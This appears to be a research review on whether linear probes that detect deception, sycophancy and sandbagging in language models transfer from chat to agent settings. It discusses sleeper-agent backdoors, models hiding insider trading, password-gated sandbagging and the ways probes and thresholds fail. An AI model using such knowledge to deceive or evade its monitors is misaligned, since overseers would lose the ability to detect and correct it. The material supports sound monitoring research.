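# Transfer of linear probes for value-relevant behavior from chat to agentic settings

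## Linear probes and what a transfer test measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to score the text for some property, such as whether it contains a lie. Safety researchers want to use probes to monitor models. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that flag potentially harmful conversations about as well as medium-sized language models do. The probes need roughly a millionth of the compute, because the monitored model has already produced the numbers they use. Researchers train most probes on short chats, or on examples in which someone instructed the model to behave well or badly. But many of the models that now need monitoring work as agents, which plan, call tools such as a browser or a database, and act on the results over many steps.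 Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a probe trained on chats still works on agents, and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

### From text to score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers, its activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a chat of 500 tokens yields 40,000 activations. Each layer adds to the running vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

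h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where the attention term brings in information from other tokens, h′_ℓ is the vector after that addition, and the MLP term transforms each token's vector separately. A token can draw only on the tokens before it. The activation at the last word of a reply may therefore reflect the whole conversation up to that word.

A linear probe scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its entries plus a bias, s(h) = w·h + b. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. The score rises as the activation moves along w and does not change when the activation moves at right angles to it. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because a large network might learn the task itself from whatever the activations contain, and its success would then reveal little about the model being probed. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give this as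 the main practical advantage of linear probes.

A linear probe's simplicity is only a partial safeguard. With 8,192 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only scores on held-out examples count. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the same probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy is subtracted from the real probe's. They add that, even with such controls, a high score shows only that the activations contain information about a property, not whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

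### Two recipes for a direction

The simpler recipe takes the mean activation of the positive examples and subtracts the mean of the negative ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A probe direction can be computed by subtracting the mean activation of one class from that of the other, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls mass-mean probing. This involves no optimization. It works best on contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the behavior, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two inputs share.

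The other recipe is logistic regression. It searches for the w and b that minimize

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(w·hᵢ + b) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w·hᵢ + b))] + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, σ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets a penalty on large weights. The first part punishes confident mistakes. The penalty restrains the probe from leaning on accidents of the training set.

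Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark give an example in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another, not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature because variation in that feature disturbs the scores. The tilt helps on data of the same kind, but on different data the disturbance may be absent or lie along another direction. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix of the data, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), can make a similar correction. Marks and Tegmark apply it only when training and test data come from the same dataset.

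Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means performs better in every setting. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the difference of means did worse on a 7-billion-parameter model and equally well on larger ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports small gaps between the two methods under most changes of register. The exception was a register labeled "note", where the difference of means scored 0.07 higher on average across four models. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that on unfamiliar data, logistic regression did better for deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means did better for sycophancy.

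### Which layer, which tokens

The best layer for a probe varies with the behavior. On the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. The way researchers choose the layer also matters, because it can inflate transfer scores. Bajwa and Poesio used only training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, the recipe and the token rule based on their performance across five kinds of true and false statement. Their transfer scores among those five kinds are therefore somewhat inflated, but their scores on other datasets do not have this problem.

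The tokens a probe is applied to can reveal the label. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs open with an instruction that the assistant is honest or deceptive, followed by the same truncated fact. A probe applied to the instruction would only need to detect the word "deceptive", so they apply it only to the fact, 7 tokens out of 56 in their sample pair.

Pooling combines the token scores into one score per transcript. The usual options are the last token, the mean, the maximum, and weighted averages. Attention pooling learns its weights in training, so the probe is no longer strictly a single weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, mean and score-weighted pooling, and poor results from the last token, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy. Their sycophantic and candid replies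 followed one template and differed mostly in the final word. The choice is harder for agents because their transcripts are long. If a lie raises the score by 3 on 20 tokens of a 2,000-token transcript, the mean rises by only 0.03. The maximum would catch the lie, but it also rises in honest transcripts as they get longer, because there are more tokens to draw from.

### Why success in one setting is weak evidence

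A behavior is value-relevant when it bears on whether a model respects the interests of the people it works for or affects. Probing studies have concentrated on deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over the accurate answer), compliance with harmful requests, and reward hacking (earning a high score on a task by defeating its purpose). Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, usually counts as a form of deception. Studies of high-stakes situations use the same methods and are useful comparisons, although high stakes are a property of the situation rather than the model's behavior.

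These behaviors are interesting because they may express something stable, in which case a detector built in one setting would work in another. A good score in one setting hardly tests that. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached a perfect score on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. On a second dataset, where, as in the first, the same answer was honest or deceptive depending only on the context, the best probe still scored 0.992 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). On a third, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.706.

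*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested, and found that they tracked the layout typical of benchmarks, even when prompt length was matched. This shows that the data usually used to train these probes could not isolate such awareness, not that models lack it.

A more basic question is whether models have stable traits for a probe to find. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks rest on the assumption that they do. Situationists in psychology and philosophy dispute the same assumption about people, citing experiments in which incidental factors, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, made subjects more helpful. For language models, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a considerable gap between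 the values that models profess in questionnaires and the choices they make in advisory scenarios. Consistent results from a questionnaire or a chat dataset may therefore come from the instrument rather than from a stable trait in the model.

### The terms of a transfer test

A transfer test trains a probe on data from a source setting and scores it on data from a different target setting, without retraining. With several datasets, the results form a transfer matrix with one row per training set and one column per test set. The diagonal entries are scores on held-out examples from the training dataset, and the off-diagonal entries are transfer scores. High transfer scores are evidence against the probe exploiting quirks of one condition, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) interprets them this way. However, they are only evidence about quirks that the conditions do not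 share. For example, if sixteen chat datasets use the same template, high transfer scores among them cannot rule out that the probe relies on the template.

A transfer score should also be compared with the target-trained ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on the target setting itself. Marks and Tegmark include such a probe as an "oracle baseline". In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, where it scored 0.606. A probe trained on the sandbagging data scored 0.869. The transferred probe therefore achieved about 29% of the target-trained probe's gain over the guessing level of 0.5. The activations contained information about sandbagging, but the source-trained direction captured little of it. If the ceiling had been 0.62, the same 0.606 would have meant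 nearly complete transfer of a very weak signal. A ceiling from a small target dataset may be too low, so it works better as a reference point than as a strict maximum.

These scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value below 0.5 means the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Ying and colleagues got about 0.28 when they trained a probe on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person and tested it on ordinary true and false statements.

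AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but an alarm needs one. Balanced accuracy uses a fixed threshold and averages the share of positives above it and the share of negatives below it, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate, a stricter measure, is the share of positives caught when the threshold is set so that only a small share of negatives, often 1%, triggers the alarm. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives in testing. A high AUROC can accompany recall near this level. If both classes have bell-shaped scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of almost exactly 50% at that false-positive rate.

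### Ranking against threshold

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for honest chats and mean 3 for lies. The difference between the scores of a random lie and a random honest chat then has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest chats and Φ(0.67), or about 75%, of lies.

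When we apply the same probe to agent transcripts, something common to all of them might add 2 to every score. For example, tool descriptions in the prompt might add the same vector c to every activation, which would change every score by w·c. Lies would still score 3 higher on average than honest transcripts, so the AUROC would still be 0.98. But honest transcripts would now have a mean score of 2, and 37% of them would cross the old threshold.

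| Setting | Threshold | AUROC | False alarms | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.33 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Agent, scores up by 2 | 2.33 | 0.98 | 37% | 99.6% | 0.81 |
| Agent, scores down by 2 | 2.33 | 0.98 | under 0.01% | 9% | 0.55 |
| Agent, scores up by 2 | 4.33 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 0.87 |

In a set of 1,000 agent transcripts containing one lie, the upward shift would produce about 370 false alarms, compared with the ten expected from the chat data. A downward shift is harder to notice and arguably worse, because the monitor raises almost no alarms and misses nine in ten lies. A transfer matrix of AUROC values would show neither shift, because each cell ranks agent transcripts only against one another. A test set with equal numbers of chats and agent transcripts would reveal part of the problem. The AUROC would drop to 0.93 because some honest agent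 transcripts would score higher than lies told in chats.

The last row of the table shows that moving the threshold to 4.33 restores the original performance. Finding that threshold requires honest agent transcripts but no examples of agents lying, which are much harder to collect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negative cases, which here are honest transcripts. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate.

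Thresholds do drift in practice. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when harmless traffic changes, and warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from what real users type. Gao measured the drift on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in tool results are meant to hijack an agent. Thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate produced 18.7% with one monitor and 20.0% with another. A third monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold set for 5%, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the planted instruction. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and so treats the test as too small to settle much. Still, the calibration and test data came from the same benchmark, and moving from chats to agents is a much larger change.

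### Three readings of a successful transfer

A probe fitted to chats may rank agent transcripts nearly as well as a probe trained on agent transcripts, and there are three possible explanations. The model may represent the behavior in a single way wherever it occurs, and the probe may have found that representation. If so, the probe should transfer to any other setting where the model shows the behavior. Alternatively, the probe may be responding to surface correlates, which are features of wording or format that accompany the label in both settings without being the behavior. Transfer should then fail once those features are gone. Ying and colleagues propose a third explanation for truthfulness, in which a model contains many directions at once, some valid across nearly all domains, some across a few and some in only one, and a probe trained in one domain picks up a mixture of them. In that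 case, transfer should vary by degrees with how much of the mixture the new setting shares with the old.

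## The case that transfer reveals one underlying feature

A probe that transfers between datasets with no common topic or wording has probably found something that the model computes. For example, one probe is fitted to half-finished sentences about whales and planets, each preceded by an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. It then ranks transcripts in which a model playing a stock trader hides an illegal trade above transcripts in which it admits the trade, even though the training sentences contain nothing about trading. The same direction must therefore separate the two kinds of sentence and the two kinds of transcript. The simplest explanation is that the model represents its own dishonesty in the same way in both datasets.

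Chance is unlikely to explain close alignment between probes, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions is typically about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. There is also reason to expect a common feature, because a model that lies has to keep track of the true answer to avoid it and keep later sentences consistent with the lie, whatever the subject. One feature that marks the current statement as false would serve in all these cases.

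If such a feature exists, there should be evidence for it besides transfer. Probes trained on different kinds of deception should have similar directions, and pushing the activations along one of these directions should make the model more or less deceptive in settings the training data never covered.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported an early result of this kind. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two texts' activations, at the final token in a middle layer, as the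 probe's direction. Scoring coding prompts along that direction, before the model had written any code, gave an AUROC of 0.993.

Several checks rule out trivial explanations. The direction cannot just represent the word "no", because the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also worked with "yes" as the positive answer. The probe was not merely detecting the year either, because its scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year. The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, and it worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and bad behaviors.

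Other checks weaken the result. Probes built from questions with an obvious right answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 puts the two class means 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 0.953 puts them 2.4 apart. The best random direction thus recovered about two-thirds of the separation. However, finding it required labeled examples of the bad behavior, which the yes/no pair did not need.

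The researchers traced this to the activations. Partway through the network, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave. Many directions will partly capture a difference that large, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence about what the yes/no pair has in common with sabotage. Anthropic suggested that the training that inserted the trigger may have produced the difference, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar one.

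### From instructed facts to insider trading

A year later, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organization, removed the artificial trigger by using Llama-3.3-70B as Meta released it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses their method, which pairs two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both continue with the same truncated fact, as in Bajwa and Poesio's later pairs. At "The blue whale is the", the model could still tell the truth or lie, so only the instruction's effect on the model's processing can separate the two classes.

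Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained probes on simple role-play scenarios. In one of their tests, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report that it used inside information. If it hides this, the researchers ask it to confirm that it used none. In another test, sandbagging, they instruct the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others. The reported AUROC values ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The insider-trading result is stronger evidence because the sandbagging prompt, like the training prompts, includes an explicit instruction to deceive. The researchers judged the performance insufficient for a robust defense.

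Natarajan and colleagues found evidence for a feature that represents intent rather than subject matter. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that these probes capture the intent to deceive. Training on facts about whales instead of planets should therefore make little difference, as we would expect if there is one underlying feature.

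The same numbers also fit poorly with the idea of a single feature for deceptive intent. If there were one, an instruction to conceal and an instruction to bluff should lead to much the same probe, and the wording should matter little. With the original instructions, Natarajan and colleagues' probe scored from 0.984, on conversations where the model tried to convince a user of something, to 0.374, on lies about known facts told under pressure. Probes trained on the target data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information was almost always present. Natarajan and colleagues recommend separate probes for separate threats and argue against looking for a universal detector.

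### Recalibration and recomputation

The most quoted practical figure from the Apollo study was a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the level that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

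The direction of the change is surprising, because averages usually vary less than single tokens, so a threshold based on averages should be lower and catch more lies. Short replies may explain it. A one-word reply with a high score is only one token among many thousands in the pool, but it counts as much as any other reply once each reply is averaged. The correction doesn't change the AUROC values, which don't depend on the chosen threshold, so the error weakens the case for using the probe as an alarm much more than the case for a shared feature.

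An independent recomputation in 2026 provides direct evidence about the shared feature. It first reproduced all nine published AUROC values exactly from Apollo's released scores. For each of five smaller models, of 1 to 9 billion parameters, it then trained a probe on each of three datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's average score was between 0.88 and 0.91. The 30 scores from testing each probe on the other two datasets averaged 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. On all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to rate sandbagging examples lower than non-sandbagging ones, with scores from 0.157 to 0.273. Differences in format between the two datasets might explain this.

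These numbers rule out a direction that any deception dataset would reveal in any model. They are weaker evidence against the original claim because the small models processed replies that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so the label "deceptive" describes another model's lie. The probes also learned from whole scenarios, in which honest and deceptive replies use different words, rather than from the matched pairs of instructions that the argument for one feature relies on most.

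The low mean also depends on choices in the set-up. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on role-play, using Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same five models. But they used a different set of labeled replies and a layer about halfway up the network instead of just over a quarter of the way. Their probe scored 0.706 on the trader's report and 0.874 on the follow-up confirmation, in addition to the sandbagging score of 0.606.

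They then looked for a better direction within the role-play data. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Keeping only 7 to 14 of the first 100 components, and still fitting the weights on role-play alone, raised the score to 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the targets themselves reached 0.936 and 0.869. So the role-play data contained nearly everything needed, but the ordinary probe had mixed it with information that did not transfer.

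That supports the one-feature reading, with two reservations. First, Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labeled examples from the target, which a monitor for a new kind of deception would not have. Second, no component was chosen for all three targets, and the sets for the trader's report and the confirmation had none in common, so those two probes are exactly at right angles in the scaled space where Yoo and Skapars fitted them. Each could still be detecting a different part of one broad feature, but the search did not find a single direction that works for every target.

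### Whether more capable models answer the objection

One reply to the 0.468 is that small models may lack a clear representation of dishonesty that larger ones have. The best evidence for this comes from Cooney and colleagues, who collected trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question again under one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested four detectors, including an Apollo-style probe trained afresh on each model, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For all four, balanced accuracy rose with the model's score on a general capability index. The Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

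Capability is not the same as size, however, and the individual results scatter widely around the trend:

| Model | Capability index | Balanced accuracy of the Apollo-style probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 |

A 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 70-billion-parameter model on which Apollo built its probe. Small size alone therefore cannot explain the failures in the recomputation, where most models had about 4 billion parameters or more.

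A bigger problem is that the trivia test hardly measures transfer between kinds of deception. The probe was trained on facts under an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and tested on trivia under prompts that encourage honesty or lying. Better scores in more capable models could reflect a clearer general feature for dishonesty or, equally, a clearer representation of the instruction itself.

One experiment by Cooney and colleagues helps decide between these. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a prompt that stated the user's gender and told the model to use this knowledge but deny having it. The lie still came from a prompt, and the model was a capable one on which the probe had scored 0.95. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, which is chance level, and AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.68. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, but the model's capability had not made the probe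 general. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy was 0.52.

Another of their detectors supports the one-feature reading more strongly. After the model replied, they asked it whether it had lied and applied a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They trained this probe on lies about which country a city is in. On the prompted lie about gender, it kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90. The model apparently has information about its own lie that carries over from geography to gender, and the follow-up question makes that information easier to find. This claim is narrower than the original one, that the feature is present while the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues conclude that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are well out of reach, though detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among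 several.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried such probes in that more modest role in a blind test. A red team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed unless the prompt contained a password or a particular format. A blue team had to identify those two, using Apollo-style probes among other methods. In the first round, the blue team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three models that were not sandbagging, and named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the blue team did not trust them enough to use them. It had some reason for caution, because the red team had previously seen deception probes fire on harmless quirks, such as overuse of double negatives, and had deliberately trained those quirks into some of the models.

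### Three behaviors on one model

Bajwa and Poesio used the same procedure to study probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, they adapted Apollo's matched instructions, using 306 true facts. For high stakes, they used 1,500 synthetic user requests of each class. For sycophancy, they used exchanges in which a professor states a belief and the assistant either echoes a false claim or gives the true answer. In 29% of the examples with true answers, the professor was right and the assistant agreed, which should stop a probe from succeeding by detecting agreement alone. They used five probes for each behavior, which differed in recipe and pooling. The table gives the best result among the five in each column.

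| Behavior | Unfamiliar test set | AUROC, held-out training data | AUROC, unfamiliar set | Recall at 1% false positives, unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar | 1.000 | 0.992 | too few honest cases |
| Deception | Role-play | 1.000 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| High stakes | Real multi-turn conversations | 0.996 | 0.774 | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 20.0% |

The result that best supports a single feature is the score on AI Liar, where the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the context. The topic and the task had changed, and the probe could not infer the label from the scored words alone. In one of the 27 scenarios, a sales assistant assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the prompt determines whether this is true. However, the probe could have inferred the label from other differences between the prompts. In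 the T-shirt pair, only the deceptive version offers the assistant a high reward for making the sale, so a feature for pressure or incentive might explain part of the score.

The other scores are much lower, and at a strict threshold the probes miss at least four cases in five. Bajwa and Poesio think the most plausible reason is that their model was smaller. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on role-play with a 70-billion-parameter model, while theirs scored 0.706. For high stakes, McKenzie and colleagues scored about 0.96 with a model of that size, while Bajwa and Poesio's matching probe scored 0.755 on the same real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio did not test a larger model. McKenzie and colleagues did compare sizes, and found scores of 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 for models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. A gain of 0.03 is far too small to explain a gap of 0.2, so at least for high stakes, most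 of the difference probably comes from something else in the set-up.

Bajwa and Poesio also describe a simpler pattern, in which scores fall further the less a test set resembles the training data. Unlike AI Liar and the arithmetic questions, the role-play and the real conversations do not keep the training format. A probe that had isolated one underlying feature should be much less sensitive to such differences.

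### Directions that also change behavior

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and observing what changes. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering had some effect on how the model judged deception but little on how deceptive its own replies were. On honest role-play transcripts, steering with the difference of means shifted the model's answer to whether the assistant was being deceptive by up to 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. When the model wrote its own replies, a second model rated their deceptiveness from 1 to 10, and steering never moved the average by more than 1.3 points from 6.7.

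*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much stronger effects in Llama-3.1-70B and is the best recent evidence for a shared component. Half of the prompts ordered the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. The other half only gave it a motive to deceive. In one of these, an assistant compiling a factory's safety log learns that reporting an injury will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A probe trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception matters more for monitoring, and there the best score was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The transferred probe therefore kept 87% of the other probe's gain over guessing. This figure is probably a little optimistic because it comes from the layer and token position that worked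 best. At two lower layers, the same kind of probe did no better than guessing.

The directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, about forty times the chance level. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction that lies along the other, which is 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but most of each direction is specific to its own setting. Finer distinctions did not transfer, since a probe trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Both halves also share a layout, with the truth in the prompt and a single question about it. This makes the test easier than one using, for example, the statements from games of Among Us that *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes in its data.

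*Rift* (2026) makes the bolder claim that deception has a largely shared geometry across different models. Activations from different models have no common axes, so the study represents each activation by its cosine similarities to 48 anchors shared by all the models. With this representation, a probe trained on a Qwen model also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which come from other developers. Within one model family, probes kept a mean AUROC of 0.873 when the prompt template changed. *Rift* acknowledges that part of the transfer is entangled with the prompts' structure. Transfer between languages held up when the prompts were matched for length, but transfer between model families was more fragile.

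Luikham's steering results are harder to attribute to wording, because they concern the model's behavior. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to prompts that only offered a motive raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Six random directions of the same strength left it between 4 and 7. Subtracting the fabrication direction turned 97% of the fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though the model had fabricated in only a few scenarios.

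However, the directions that steered best differed from those that detected best. Luikham took the best steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.60 even on the kind of data it was trained on. At that token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01, measured a few layers above those that Luikham steered. Both directions still made the model more deceptive. Directions from the reply, where the overlap is substantial, also steered fabrication, but only to a score of about 41. Two nearly unrelated directions can still contribute to the same later decision to deceive, so a common feature may exist further along in the computation, though it would not simply be the direction that a probe finds.

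## The case that transfer reveals shared surface features

A probe may also transfer because of surface correlates. If the lies in two datasets follow an instruction to play a character, and the honest answers do not, a probe that detects the instruction will score well on both. The model may still represent dishonesty the same way in both datasets, but the transfer score is not evidence that it does.

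### A model with two features

Suppose that each activation is the sum of a behavior feature, a format feature and noise:

h = a·y·u + b·f·v + noise

Here y is +1 when the behavior is present and −1 when it is absent, and f is +1 for one format and −1 for the other. The directions u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, a and b are the strengths of the two features, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The two classes are equally common in the training data, as are the two formats, and ρ is the correlation between y and f. If ρ is 1, all the positive examples have one format and all the negative examples have the other.

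Positive examples have a mean activation of a·u + bρ·v, because f averages ρ among them. Negative examples have the opposite mean. The difference of means is therefore

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2(a·u + bρ·v)

A probe with the direction w = a·u + bρ·v gives each activation the score

w·h = a²·y + b²ρ·f + noise with standard deviation √(a² + b²ρ²)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 3, assuming that a change of format moves activations more than a lie does. If ρ is 0, the direction is u. The mean scores of the two classes are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, whatever formats the target contains. If ρ is 1, format affects the score nine times as much as behavior does, and the AUROC depends on the target's formats.

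| Training correlation ρ | Format in the target set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.92 |
| 1 | Goes with the label, as in training | 1.00 |
| 1 | The same for every example | 0.67 |
| 1 | Unrelated to the label | 0.59 |
| 1 | Goes against the label | below 0.001 |

When every target has the same format, format cannot affect the ranking. The class means are only 2 apart, while the standard deviation of the noise has grown to √10, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√20). When format goes against the label, positive examples average 1 − 9 = −8 and negative ones average 8, so the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

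The behavior feature is equally strong in every row. A set of agent transcripts that all contain tool calls resembles the single-format row, and a probe trained on it would reach 0.92. A transfer score of 0.67 on that set would therefore be poor evidence that the model represents the behavior weakly.

Exceptions to the correlation in the training set reduce the danger if the training method uses them. With ρ at 0.9, the difference of means scores only 0.69 on a target with a single format. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix raises the score to 0.84, because the exceptions make format vary within each class and the correction reduces the weight on directions that vary within a class. With ρ at 0.5, the same correction raises the score from 0.78 to 0.92. With ρ at 1, there are no exceptions, so no training method can separate the two features.

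A probe can put weight on a correlated feature even if the behavior feature alone classifies every example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a probe that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution when some direction separates the training data completely. The correlated feature only has to predict the correct class on the few examples nearest the boundary. Using it widens the gap there, although accuracy cannot improve.

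### Perfect transfer from a shared template

*Rift* reports an experiment in which the researcher collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history, then trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six transfer scores were 1.000. But the prompts for the false answers all used the same template, which opened with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the prompts for the honest answers were short, direct questions.

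This is the second row of the table above, where format correlates with the label in both source and target. The two-feature model gives an AUROC of 1.00 there even when a is 0, which is the case where the activations contain no information about deception. *Rift* acknowledges that its probe may have learned the template. In the test from geography to science, the score was at least 0.965 at every layer. This is also easier to explain if the probe detects a template than if it detects falsehood, since the early layers come before most of the processing needed to tell whether an answer is false.

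A later test in the same work replaced the fiction game with a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When both the template and the model family changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821 and 16 of 18 transfers were statistically significant, so the template does not explain all of the transfer. Length might explain some of the remainder, because the prompts for lies were longer. After the researcher padded the honest prompts with filler to match, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, and *Rift* leaves open whether length or the filler itself caused the drop.

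### What scores below chance mean

An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two classes well but ranks them in reverse order. On a reasonably large test set, this happens only if the probe detects something that correlated positively with the label in training and correlates negatively with it in the target. With a = 1 and b = 3, a training correlation above 1/9 is enough to bring AUROC below 0.5 on a target where format is always the opposite of what the label would predict in training.

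A score far below chance is therefore stronger evidence of an unwanted correlate than a drop to 0.6, which noise or a weak representation could also cause. But such a score does not show that the model lacks a feature for the behavior. Reversing the monitor's sign would not fix it either, because nobody would know in advance which settings need the reversal.

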